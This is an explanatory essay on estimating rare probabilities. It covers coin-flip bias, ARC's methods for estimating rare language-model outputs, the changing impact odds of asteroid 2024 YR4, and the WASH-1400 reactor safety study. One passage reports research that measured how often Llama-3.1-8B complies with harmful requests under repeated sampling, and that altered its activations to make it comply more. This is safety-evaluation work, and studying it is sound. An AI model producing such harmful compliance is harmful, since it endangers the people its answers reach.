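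Mechanics alone can't determine how much people's tosses wobble, so Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery measured this in a modest number of tosses, using high-speed video and coins with ribbons attached. Their process model, which combined mechanics with these measurements, gave a probability of about 51 per cent that a coin lands on the side it started on.

### Counting 350,757 flips

Earlier coin-tossing experiments could not test the prediction. John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 flips and Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000, but neither record shows which side was up at the start. If half the flips start with heads up and half with tails up, a same-side bias has no effect on the total number of heads.

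An exception was a set of 40,000 flips by Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku, who made 20,000 each. Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times, or 51.2 per cent. Ku always started with tails up and got tails 10,014 times, or 50.1 per cent. These results left it unclear whether there was a bias toward the side that started up.

Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, estimates that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51 per cent from 50 with any confidence. That standard is demanding, because the difference is already two standard errors with 10,000 flips and is ten with 250,000. By either standard, calculating the probability took far fewer tosses than a convincing count would.

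Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 coin flips for *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 currencies and denominations, some of them in sessions of up to 12 hours. They worked in sequences of about 100 flips, choosing the first starting side at random and starting each later flip from the side that had just landed up. They caught the coin in the hand, wrote down the result and filmed themselves.

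The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 50.6 to 50.9. Heads came up in 50.01 per cent of flips, so the coins themselves showed no sign of bias.

This strongly supports the prediction, but same-side rates varied widely between tossers, from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. Thirty-eight of the 48 tossers had rates above one half, and chance could explain why each of the other ten fell below it. The model allows for such differences because people wobble their coins by different amounts. By the formula above, a rate of 60 per cent would require an axis tilted about 29 degrees from Keller's ideal, compared with 10 degrees for a rate of 51 per cent.

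The differences also affect how much evidence the flips provide, because a thousand flips by one person are weaker evidence about people in general than a thousand flips by many. Bartoš and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁷ in favour of the predicted bias over no bias when they treated all 350,757 flips as independent trials of one process. When they allowed for variation between people and coins, it fell to 2,359, which is still strong evidence. In the model with variation between people, the estimated average was 51.0 per cent and the interval widened to between 50.5 and 51.5. This interval includes the predicted 51 per cent, which the interval from the simpler model narrowly excludes.

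Leaving out the two people with the highest rates lowers the overall figure only to 50.7 per cent, still nearly eight standard errors above one half if the flips are independent, so a few extreme tossers probably didn't produce the result. Bias from tossers who wanted the prediction to be true is harder to rule out, because nearly all of them co-wrote the paper and presumably knew what to expect, though anyone can check their records against the videos.

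The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins, perhaps because practice reduced the wobble. The best estimate for the next toss therefore depends on who is flipping and how many coins they have already flipped. An estimate of 50.8 per cent is sensible for a stranger, but something nearer 60 would be better for the person with the highest rate, at least early in a session.

### Rare outputs of a language model

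A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If it always outputs the token with the highest logit, its output depends only on its input, just as a coin's landing depends only on its launch. The probability of a particular output is then the total probability of the inputs that produce it.

Some outputs are too rare to find by running the model on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is interested in these outputs because people use a released model far more often than its developers can test it, and even one catastrophic output might be unacceptable. ARC's paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024; ICLR conference, 2025) compares several ways to estimate such probabilities.

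The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and English words in a meaningless order. Each token in an input was independent of the others. The task was to estimate, for each model and kind of input, the probability that the model would output a given target token.

To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind and counted the outputs. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could use only as much computation as about 65,000 model runs. For a token with a probability of one in ten million, that many ordinary samples would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including the token even once.

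Poincaré's argument doesn't help here because the inputs that lead to a rare token don't form thin, regular bands. Changing the kind of input can change the token's probability enormously, so estimating it requires a closer look at the model.

### Importance sampling

One approach is to make the rare event common in the sample and then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose an input has two tokens, each drawn evenly from 1,000 possibilities, and only one of the million pairs triggers the target output. The probability of that output is one in a million, so ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to estimate it.

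We can instead sample from a distribution that picks the triggering token half the time in each position, so that a quarter of the samples trigger the target. These samples are more likely than under the original distribution, so we weight each one by its original probability divided by its new one, which is (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)², or four in a million. Multiplying this weight by a quarter gives the right answer, one in a million, and a hundred samples are enough to get close to it.

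Finding a good new distribution is hard without knowing which inputs trigger the target. Wu and Hilton tried two methods. One scores each token in each position using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would raise the target's logit. It then draws high-scoring tokens more often, but still chooses the token in each position independently, so it works badly if the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

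The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it uses gradients again to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs that give the target a high logit more often. It can therefore find combinations of tokens, but the sampling is more complicated.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a search may find no triggering inputs, and the estimate is then zero.

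### Activation extrapolation

The alternative is to run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its logits, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the target output. This doesn't require finding even one input that produces that output.

In the simplest version, Wu and Hilton recorded the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each input and treated it as normally distributed. Suppose the target's logit is on average 10 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target only if the gap falls five standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is 2.2 instead, the probability is nearly ten times higher. Small errors in the fitted distribution therefore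 cause large errors in the estimated probability, and the tail may not be normal.

Their more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the last set of activations before the model computes its logits. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations for each.
2. Split each record into a part that lies along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
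3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Calculate the share of these that would make the target's logit the highest.

Pairing the two parts across 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the real inputs used to compute the true values. But the calculation assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The extra combinations are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

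### Which method won

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of activation extrapolation, though extrapolation still beat ordinary sampling. Of the two extrapolation methods, quadratic logit decomposition did better, and the simple normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant. ARC also reported that the gradient-scoring method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because the larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

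Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss penalizes underestimates more. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, with a formula whose constants they had fitted using the true probabilities, which someone estimating the probability of a real rare event would not have.

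ARC still had a reason to keep working on the internals. A model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 binary digits. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random, however, gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, for that hash. This is a good estimate if the scrambling is as thorough as cryptographers believe, but nobody could confirm it by counting.

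### Later results

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a new method, which works on activations, to the same models and inputs. The method divides the rare event into stages, so a one-in-a-billion event could become nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage it keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, varies the copies slightly, and measures what share gets past the next threshold. Multiplying the shares gives the estimate.

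With a score that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends partly on whether the user would rather overestimate or underestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Parulekar and Liu scored these estimates without the earlier adjustment.

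Importance sampling has also worked on larger chat models, for a different problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question when its output was partly random. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74 per cent.

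To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's activations so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 ordinary samples can only check probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

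ARC itself turned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated average outputs directly from a network's weights, the numbers that define its connections, without running it on any inputs. Their method starts with the known distribution of inputs and tracks, layer by layer, its mean, spread and a few measures of how it departs from a normal distribution. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling was worse than guessing zero for probabilities that small.

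These networks had random, untrained weights. In a wide random network, each number is a sum of many small, unrelated contributions, so its distribution stays close to normal. Training can create dependencies that break this pattern, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method would need to change to handle them. Even very small trained networks are difficult. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, ARC writes that matching random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, would be a major breakthrough. The 2026 paper also didn't compare its method with importance sampling, so it doesn't overturn the earlier ranking.

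### Probabilities below the reach of counting

Wu and Hilton went no lower than probabilities of one in a billion because they had to count the events. Even at that probability, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples of a token, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of the "true" value at about 48 per cent. Measuring a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ equally well would take about a million times as many runs.

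Below that limit, the methods would still produce estimates, but nobody could check them against a count to see which was most accurate. The methods' ranking on more common events may not hold for rarer ones, because their errors change with rarity. Quadratic logit decomposition, for example, overestimates more as tokens get rarer.

The people making these estimates also had advantages that are unusual for one-time events. Coins obey well-understood mechanics, and the researchers could measure the wobble. Wu and Hilton had every weight of their models and chose the distribution of inputs themselves. Their success is a reason to trust probabilities derived from a process understood this well. It doesn't show that a model of another process includes every way the event could happen, or that its starting conditions are realistic.

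Keller's mathematics was correct, but his model left out the coin's wobble, which changes the answer by about one percentage point. That error is too small to matter when deciding who kicks off a football match. But if a model put the probability of a disaster at one in a million and left out something that added one percentage point, its estimate would be too low by a factor of about 10,000.

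## Asteroid 2024 YR4: the odds of one collision on one day

An asteroid's motion is easier to model than a coin toss, because gravity is almost the only thing that affects it over a few years. If astronomers knew exactly where an asteroid was and how fast it was moving, they could say whether it would hit the Earth or the Moon on a given day. The odds they published for 2024 YR4 came almost entirely from small errors in measuring its position.

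### Fourteen months of changing odds

The ATLAS asteroid survey discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to severely damage a local area, and orbits the Sun every four years. The three centres that calculate impact odds, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group called NEODyS, soon found a small chance that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

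The odds grew as observers measured more positions. They passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and 2024 YR4 became the first asteroid since 2004 to be rated above level 2 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a week without new data around February's full moon, followed by observations with some of the largest telescopes on Earth, because the asteroid was by then too faint for smaller ones.

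On 18 February NASA put the probability of an Earth impact at 3.1 per cent, the highest it had recorded for an object of this size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent. Both estimates then fell almost to zero within about a week, while the odds of a collision with the Moon rose. The January figure below comes from *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), and the February figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

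| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 1.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | excluded | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | excluded | excluded |

The centres formally excluded an Earth impact in 2032 on 8 March 2025. Telescopes on the ground lost sight of the asteroid later that month, and the James Webb Space Telescope followed it until May. Webb photographed it again in February 2026, although most astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 for another look. The asteroid was then about as bright as an almond would be at the distance of the Moon. The new positions ruled out the lunar impact and an Earth impact in 2047, which had been very unlikely but still possible.

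### From telescope images to odds

A telescope image shows where an asteroid was in the sky at a particular moment, often to within a few tenths of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Six numbers define its orbit: three for its position at some chosen time and three for its velocity. For any choice of these numbers, astronomers can calculate where the asteroid should have appeared in each image. They then look for the choice that minimises

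S = Σ (observed position − calculated position)² ÷ σ²

where σ is the standard error of each observation. This is the method of least squares. Dividing by σ² gives precise observations more influence than rough ones.

Many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. The fit therefore produces a covariance matrix, a six-by-six table that describes how far off each of the orbit's six numbers might be and how the errors are related. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, so do the possible orbits. Astronomers can draw thousands of orbits from this distribution and treat each as the path of an imaginary asteroid, called a clone. They can then calculate where each clone would be on 22 December 2032 and what share of the clones would hit Earth.

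Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, made 10,000 clones from NASA's June 2025 orbit, and 410 of them hit the Moon. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, ran another 10,000 with different software and got 426 hits. With 10,000 draws and a probability near 4 per cent, the number of hits has a standard error of about 20, so the two counts agree. This is good evidence that both groups calculated the paths correctly. Both took their measurement errors from the same kind of published solution, so the agreement is no evidence that those errors were right.

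The model of the asteroid's motion left out very little. One omission was the Yarkovsky effect, the very slight push an asteroid gets from giving off heat absorbed from sunlight. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that a plausible range for this push would widen the uncertainty in their 2032 prediction by only 5 per cent. Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the effect may become measurable at later encounters.

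By 2032 the clones form a long, thin line, because astronomers knew the plane of the orbit well but were less sure how far along it the asteroid would be. If their estimate of its four-year orbital period is off by five minutes, the asteroid will be ten minutes early or late after two orbits, and Earth moves about 18,000 km in ten minutes. The odds of a collision depend on how much of the line crosses the target.

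### Working out the lunar odds

Because the line is so thin, one coordinate is enough to describe where the asteroid will pass. De Wit and colleagues measure it on a plane through the centre of Earth, perpendicular to the asteroid's approach. With data up to May 2025, the predicted coordinate was −269,000 km with a standard error of 23,000 km, so Earth, at zero, was already more than eleven standard errors away.

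To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to pass between −260,500 and −257,870 km. This window is 2,630 km wide, which is less than the Moon's diameter, probably because the line of clones crossed the Moon well south of its centre. The near edge of the window is 8,500 km from the prediction, or 0.370 standard errors, and the far edge is 11,130 km away, or 0.484 standard errors. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard errors, then

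P(lunar impact) = Φ(0.484) − Φ(0.370) ≈ 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042

The result, 4.2 per cent, is very close to NASA's 4.3 per cent and to both clone counts.

In February 2026 Webb measured eight new positions of the asteroid, each to within about 0.05 arcseconds. Three teams analysed the images separately and got consistent results. The asteroid was roughly half an arcsecond from where it would have been if it were going to hit the Moon, a difference of about ten times the measurement error.

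The new positions also extended the period of observation by eight months, which NASA says mattered even more than the precision of the measurements. The new positions reduced the standard error of the 2032 coordinate from 23,000 km to 720 km, and the new prediction was −280,610 km. The near edge of the impact window was 20,110 km from that prediction, or about 28 standard errors. A normal distribution gives an error that large a probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, though a mistake in the analysis would be far more likely than that. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.

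### Why the odds rose before they fell

The odds of an Earth impact tripled in the weeks before they collapsed, which may look as if astronomers had been getting it wrong. But this can happen even if every calculation is correct. As an illustration, suppose the best estimate for the lunar encounter had stayed at −269,000 km throughout, and only the standard error had changed:

| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
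|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 3,000 km | 0.2% |
| 720 km | effectively 0 |

When the standard error is very large, the possible positions cover a wide range and the Moon takes up only a small part of it. As the range shrinks, the Moon takes up a larger share, until the range becomes too narrow to include the Moon. For a small target, the odds are highest when the standard error equals the distance from the best estimate to the target. Here that distance is about 9,800 km, so the odds could not have risen above about 6.5 per cent unless the best estimate changed.

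In reality the best estimate moves too. According to a 2026 paper by Farnocchia and others, the odds of an Earth impact rose while Earth was in the core of the uncertainty region and fell as Earth moved into its tail. The planetary astronomer Andrew Rivkin told IFLScience that the same improvements to the estimate moved the asteroid's predicted position away from Earth and towards the Moon, so the odds of a lunar impact rose as the odds of an Earth impact fell.

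At the time, nobody could know how far the odds would rise. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides from 4 February, used simulated observations to show how the odds might change by the time the asteroid faded from view. In the worst case they rose above 20 per cent, but they were most likely to drop below 0.1 per cent.

Astronomers should not expect the odds of impact to rise on average, even though ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes an initial rise as a well-understood pattern. If astronomers had good reason on Monday to think Friday's odds would average 3 per cent, they should already have said 3 per cent on Monday. While Earth is near the middle of the region where the asteroid might pass, a small improvement in the data usually raises the odds slightly and occasionally lowers them by more, so the changes balance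 out on average.

Calibration also limits how often a small published risk should grow. No more than a third of the asteroids that reach 1 per cent should go on to reach 3 per cent. About three in a hundred of those that reach 3 per cent should hit, so if more than a third of the original group got that far, more than one in a hundred of the group would hit, and the 1 per cent estimate would have been too low.

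### How the odds depend on the assumed errors

Astronomers have to estimate the standard error of every observation used in the calculation. In January 2025 the three centres were getting somewhat different results. According to Farnocchia's slides, they met to compare how they weighted observations and which ones they rejected as outliers. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that their estimates should all cross 1 per cent at the same time, since an official warning would follow. Their close agreement after that was therefore partly due to coordination.

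Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, tested how much the assumed errors mattered. They sorted the observations into three groups by the asteroid's brightness, measured how far each group scattered around the fitted orbit, and adjusted its standard errors to match. They did this both with and without a rule that removed any observation more than three standard errors from the fit. For data up to 19 February, the chance of an Earth impact came out as follows:

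| | Usual standard errors | Adjusted standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers removed | 2.8% | 0.011% |
| All observations kept | 3.2% | 5.1% |

The two figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 450, although they come from the same telescopes, laws of motion and method of adjusting errors. Vavilov and colleagues prefer the version with outliers removed, in which the odds never reached 0.5 per cent and so would not have triggered a warning. That version predicted later observations better than the usual method did for seven of the ten cut-off dates they tried.

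There is reason to be cautious about it, though. The adjustment shrank the standard errors to about 15 to 30 per cent of their usual size, and the outlier rule then removed about a quarter of the observations. If errors followed a normal distribution with those standard errors, the rule should have removed fewer than one in a hundred. Either large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies or the adjusted standard errors are too small. Vavilov and colleagues also did this work after everyone knew the asteroid would miss Earth.

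The choice of errors made less difference for the Moon. With all the data, the usual errors gave a collision probability of 2.5 per cent and the adjusted ones 3.7 per cent, compared with NASA's 4.3 per cent. The lunar odds are probably best treated as a few per cent.

The odds become less reliable when they depend on a process that scientists understand less well. Wiegert and colleagues studied whether debris from a lunar impact could damage satellites. Of their 10,000 clones, 410 hit the Moon, and 81 of those struck places from which more than 10 per cent of the escaping debris would reach Earth, so the chance of such an impact was about 0.8 per cent. But they assumed that all the debris would leave at 2.6 km per second, close to the speed that sends the most to Earth. A second group, He and colleagues, used a range of speeds from a simulated impact and found that even from favourable sites,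 only 5 to 6 per cent would arrive over a century. The two groups agreed closely on the chance of a collision, but much less on how much debris would reach Earth.

### What the 4.3 per cent described

When NASA ruled out the lunar impact, it explained that the asteroid's path had not changed, only knowledge of it had improved. The asteroid had been going to miss all along, so the 4.3 per cent was a degree of belief about a fact already settled, like the odds on a coin that has landed but is still under someone's hand.

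Some of the evidence may have existed since 2016. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) searched old survey images for the asteroid, along a strip of sky less than an arcsecond wide and up to 35 arcminutes long, slightly more than the width of a full moon. They found faint marks that fitted a single orbit, which would take the asteroid past the Moon at a distance of 22,001 km, give or take 49 km. That is just over one standard error from the distance that Webb's data gave, and they made the prediction before NASA announced Webb's result. If the marks are the asteroid, anyone who had found them earlier could have given much lower odds than 4.3 per cent.

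They also noticed that two other images from August 2016 covered every position that would have led to a lunar impact but didn't show the asteroid. This was further evidence of a miss, although Farnocchia's slides advise using such negative observations only as a last resort, because they are hard to interpret.

The odds therefore depended on the available telescopes and archives as well as on the asteroid. De Wit and colleagues imagine a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was still above 1 per cent. Without Webb, the estimate would have stayed above 1 per cent, even though 2024 YR4 was going to miss on that same orbit.

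The 4.3 per cent is still based on evidence. Astronomers have measured the positions of many asteroids and can compare them with later, better orbits, so they know roughly how often errors of a given size occur. They then use orbital mechanics to turn those error frequencies into a probability for one encounter. The miss alone is only weak evidence that the probability was right. The predicted coordinate was a stronger test because it could have been wrong by many standard errors, and it was wrong by half of one.

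Farnocchia's slides put the average time between Earth impacts by asteroids of this size at about 5,000 years. Someone who knew only this rate would give an impact on any particular day a probability of about one in 1.8 million. Wiegert and colleagues also give about 5,000 years as the average time between lunar impacts that leave craters of the size 2024 YR4 would have made. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because Earth is a target more than 13 times larger than the Moon. Scaling down the rate for Earth gives one such lunar impact in about 67,000 years, or one chance in 25 million on a given day. The 4.3 per cent probability of a lunar impact on 22 December 2032 was therefore about 80,000 times the chance on an ordinary day if the crater figure is right, and about a million times if the scaled-down rate is right.

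The low background rate of impacts was not a reason to reduce the 4.3 per cent estimate. Impacts are rare because few asteroids come this close, and observations had already shown that this one would.

The impact rate offers a rough check on calibration. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach 1 per cent hits Earth, there should be about a hundred such alerts for each impact, or one every 50 years. There have been two since 2004, for 2024 YR4 and Apophis. Apophis is about 375 metres across, and its odds reached almost 3 per cent in December 2004, before astronomers found older images that removed most of the risk. If alerts come once in 50 years on average, the chance of two or more in 20 years is about 6 per cent. That is mildly surprising, but starting the count with one of the alerts makes it seem more surprising than it is, and two cases are too few to show that the published odds are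 too high.

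## Reactor meltdown: estimating an accident before the first one

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but a nuclear power station has thousands of parts and a staff who sometimes make mistakes. In the early 1970s, American engineers had to estimate how likely the core of a large commercial reactor was to overheat and melt, although none had yet done so. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed the main attempt, which took about 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors in the United States, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which most writers call by its report number, WASH-1400.

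The operating record was too short to show how likely a meltdown was. Reactors of this kind had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. The rule of succession therefore gives a chance of about one in 200 per reactor per year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 67. A 1957 government report had put the chance of a much worse accident, in which the containment building also failed, at around one in a million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, that figure came from a poll of experts, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

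A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. If nothing removes this heat, the fuel melts. A meltdown can start with a loss of coolant, for example through a burst pipe, or with a transient, any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a power cut. In nearly every case, safety systems also have to fail before the core melts. Engineers had records of failed pumps and valves, though nobody had any of melted cores.

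### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure and follows its possible consequences forward. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the study as the first large-scale use of these methods and draw on it for estimating risks from AI. They think, however, that the methods fit AI systems poorly without major changes.

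Suppose that in an invented reactor a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years on average. The event tree then divides at each system that should respond:

| Emergency cooling | Sprays in the containment building | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays intact |
| Fails | Work | Core melts, sprays trap much of the radioactivity |
| Fails | Fail | Core melts, more radioactivity can escape |

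Next, we use a fault tree to find the chance that emergency cooling fails. The system has one water tank and two pumps, and either pump is enough. It fails if the tank is empty or if the first pump and the second pump both fail. We add the probabilities for an "or", which is accurate enough when they are small, and multiply them for an "and" if the failures are independent.

If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. If the tank is empty once in 100,000 demands, or 10 times in a million, emergency cooling fails 11 times in a million. Multiplying by the one-in-100 annual chance of a broken pipe gives one core melt in about 9 million reactor-years by this route. If the sprays fail once in 100 demands, the larger release happens once in about 900 million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team worked through thousands of such paths and added the probabilities of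 those that ended in a melted core.

The method works because small failures are common enough to count. If 100 plants each test two pumps every month, they run 2,400 pump tests a year, enough to soon detect a failure rate of one in 1,000. The same plants would test the pair together only 1,200 times a year, so they would wait more than 800 years on average to see a one-in-a-million double failure.

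The real data were patchy, so the team borrowed many failure rates from other industries and used expert judgement where it found none. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) mostly accepted this borrowing, but noted that some estimates rested on only a few data points and that a part might behave differently in the extreme conditions of an accident. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail before extending its results to 100.

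### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the pumps' failure rates assumes that one pump's failure makes the other's no more likely. But the same fire, flood, power cut or maintenance error can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let p be the chance that a given pump fails and β the share of its failures that have a cause affecting both pumps. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

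With p at one in 1,000, a small β makes a large difference:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

If a tenth of failures share a cause, a double failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if the pumps were independent. Adding a third pump hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three. The chance that they all fail on a given demand stays at about one in 10,000, whereas for three independent pumps it would be one in a billion.

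The simple product is within a factor of two of the right answer only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause. To be confident of that, engineers would need to see about 3,000 pump failures, none with a shared cause, by the rule of three. This would take about 1,250 years at 2,400 tests a year. Engineers can therefore measure each pump's failure rate from a far shorter record than they would need to show that the pumps fail independently.

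Rasmussen's team knew about the problem but sometimes dealt with it badly. In one calculation, they estimated the chance that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. The arithmetic implies that a single rod fails once in 10,000 demands. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion demands. If 1 per cent of single failures involved all the rods, the figure would be one in a million. The team multiplied these two bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and an ordinary average of the two bounds would have given about one in two million, 500 times the team's answer.

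They preferred a calculation by NRC staff based on an actual failure. During a test in Germany, operators had found the entire emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor not working. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system is not working for 0.0015 × 2/52 of the time, or about 6 parts in 100,000. That is four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

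A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report, showed that one cause can disable several systems that should be independent. Human error started the fire, and it affected several systems because cables were closer together than the rules allowed. Seven of a reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves stopped working early on. The other four stopped after five and a half hours, leaving only a pump that was too small to supply water for long. The staff got the valves working again in time and shut the reactor down safely.

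In an appendix, Rasmussen's team asked how likely it was that the last four valves would have failed sooner. It used a standard equation for random failures, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, and got 63 per cent. But the valves ran on compressed air from a common tank and stopped when the air ran out, so the equation did not describe how they failed. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to saying that a car which has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

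### The estimate and its error bounds

The team's total was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, or from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. With the 100 reactors it expected to be running by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year that one of them would melt. The team said it could not prove it had considered every important sequence of failures, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

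The NRC appointed the Lewis panel in 1977, after complaints from Congress. Its seven members could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They agreed that the error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of 5 was too small, but they declined to propose another. Weak treatment of common causes of failure tended to make the estimate too low. But the team that produced it had also made some deliberately pessimistic assumptions and had given little credit to operators who improvise, as those at Browns Ferry had done. One panel member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

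Some of the study's defenders thought its estimate was pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. It agreed with the panel that the error bars were too small, by its estimate by a factor of 13.

Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the panel had no reason to believe Rasmussen's group had understated the risk, only that it had understated the uncertainty. The two are harder to separate than this suggests. The figure of one in 20,000 was a median, meaning that the team thought the true rate equally likely to be higher or lower. The number of accidents to expect depends instead on the mean, which rises as the range gets wider. Suppose that the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution, as the team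 usually assumed, and that the error bounds enclose 90 per cent of it:

| Uncertainty either way | Median rate | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,400 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Factor of 25 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

Someone who kept the team's median but thought its knowledge much poorer should therefore have expected several times as many meltdowns.

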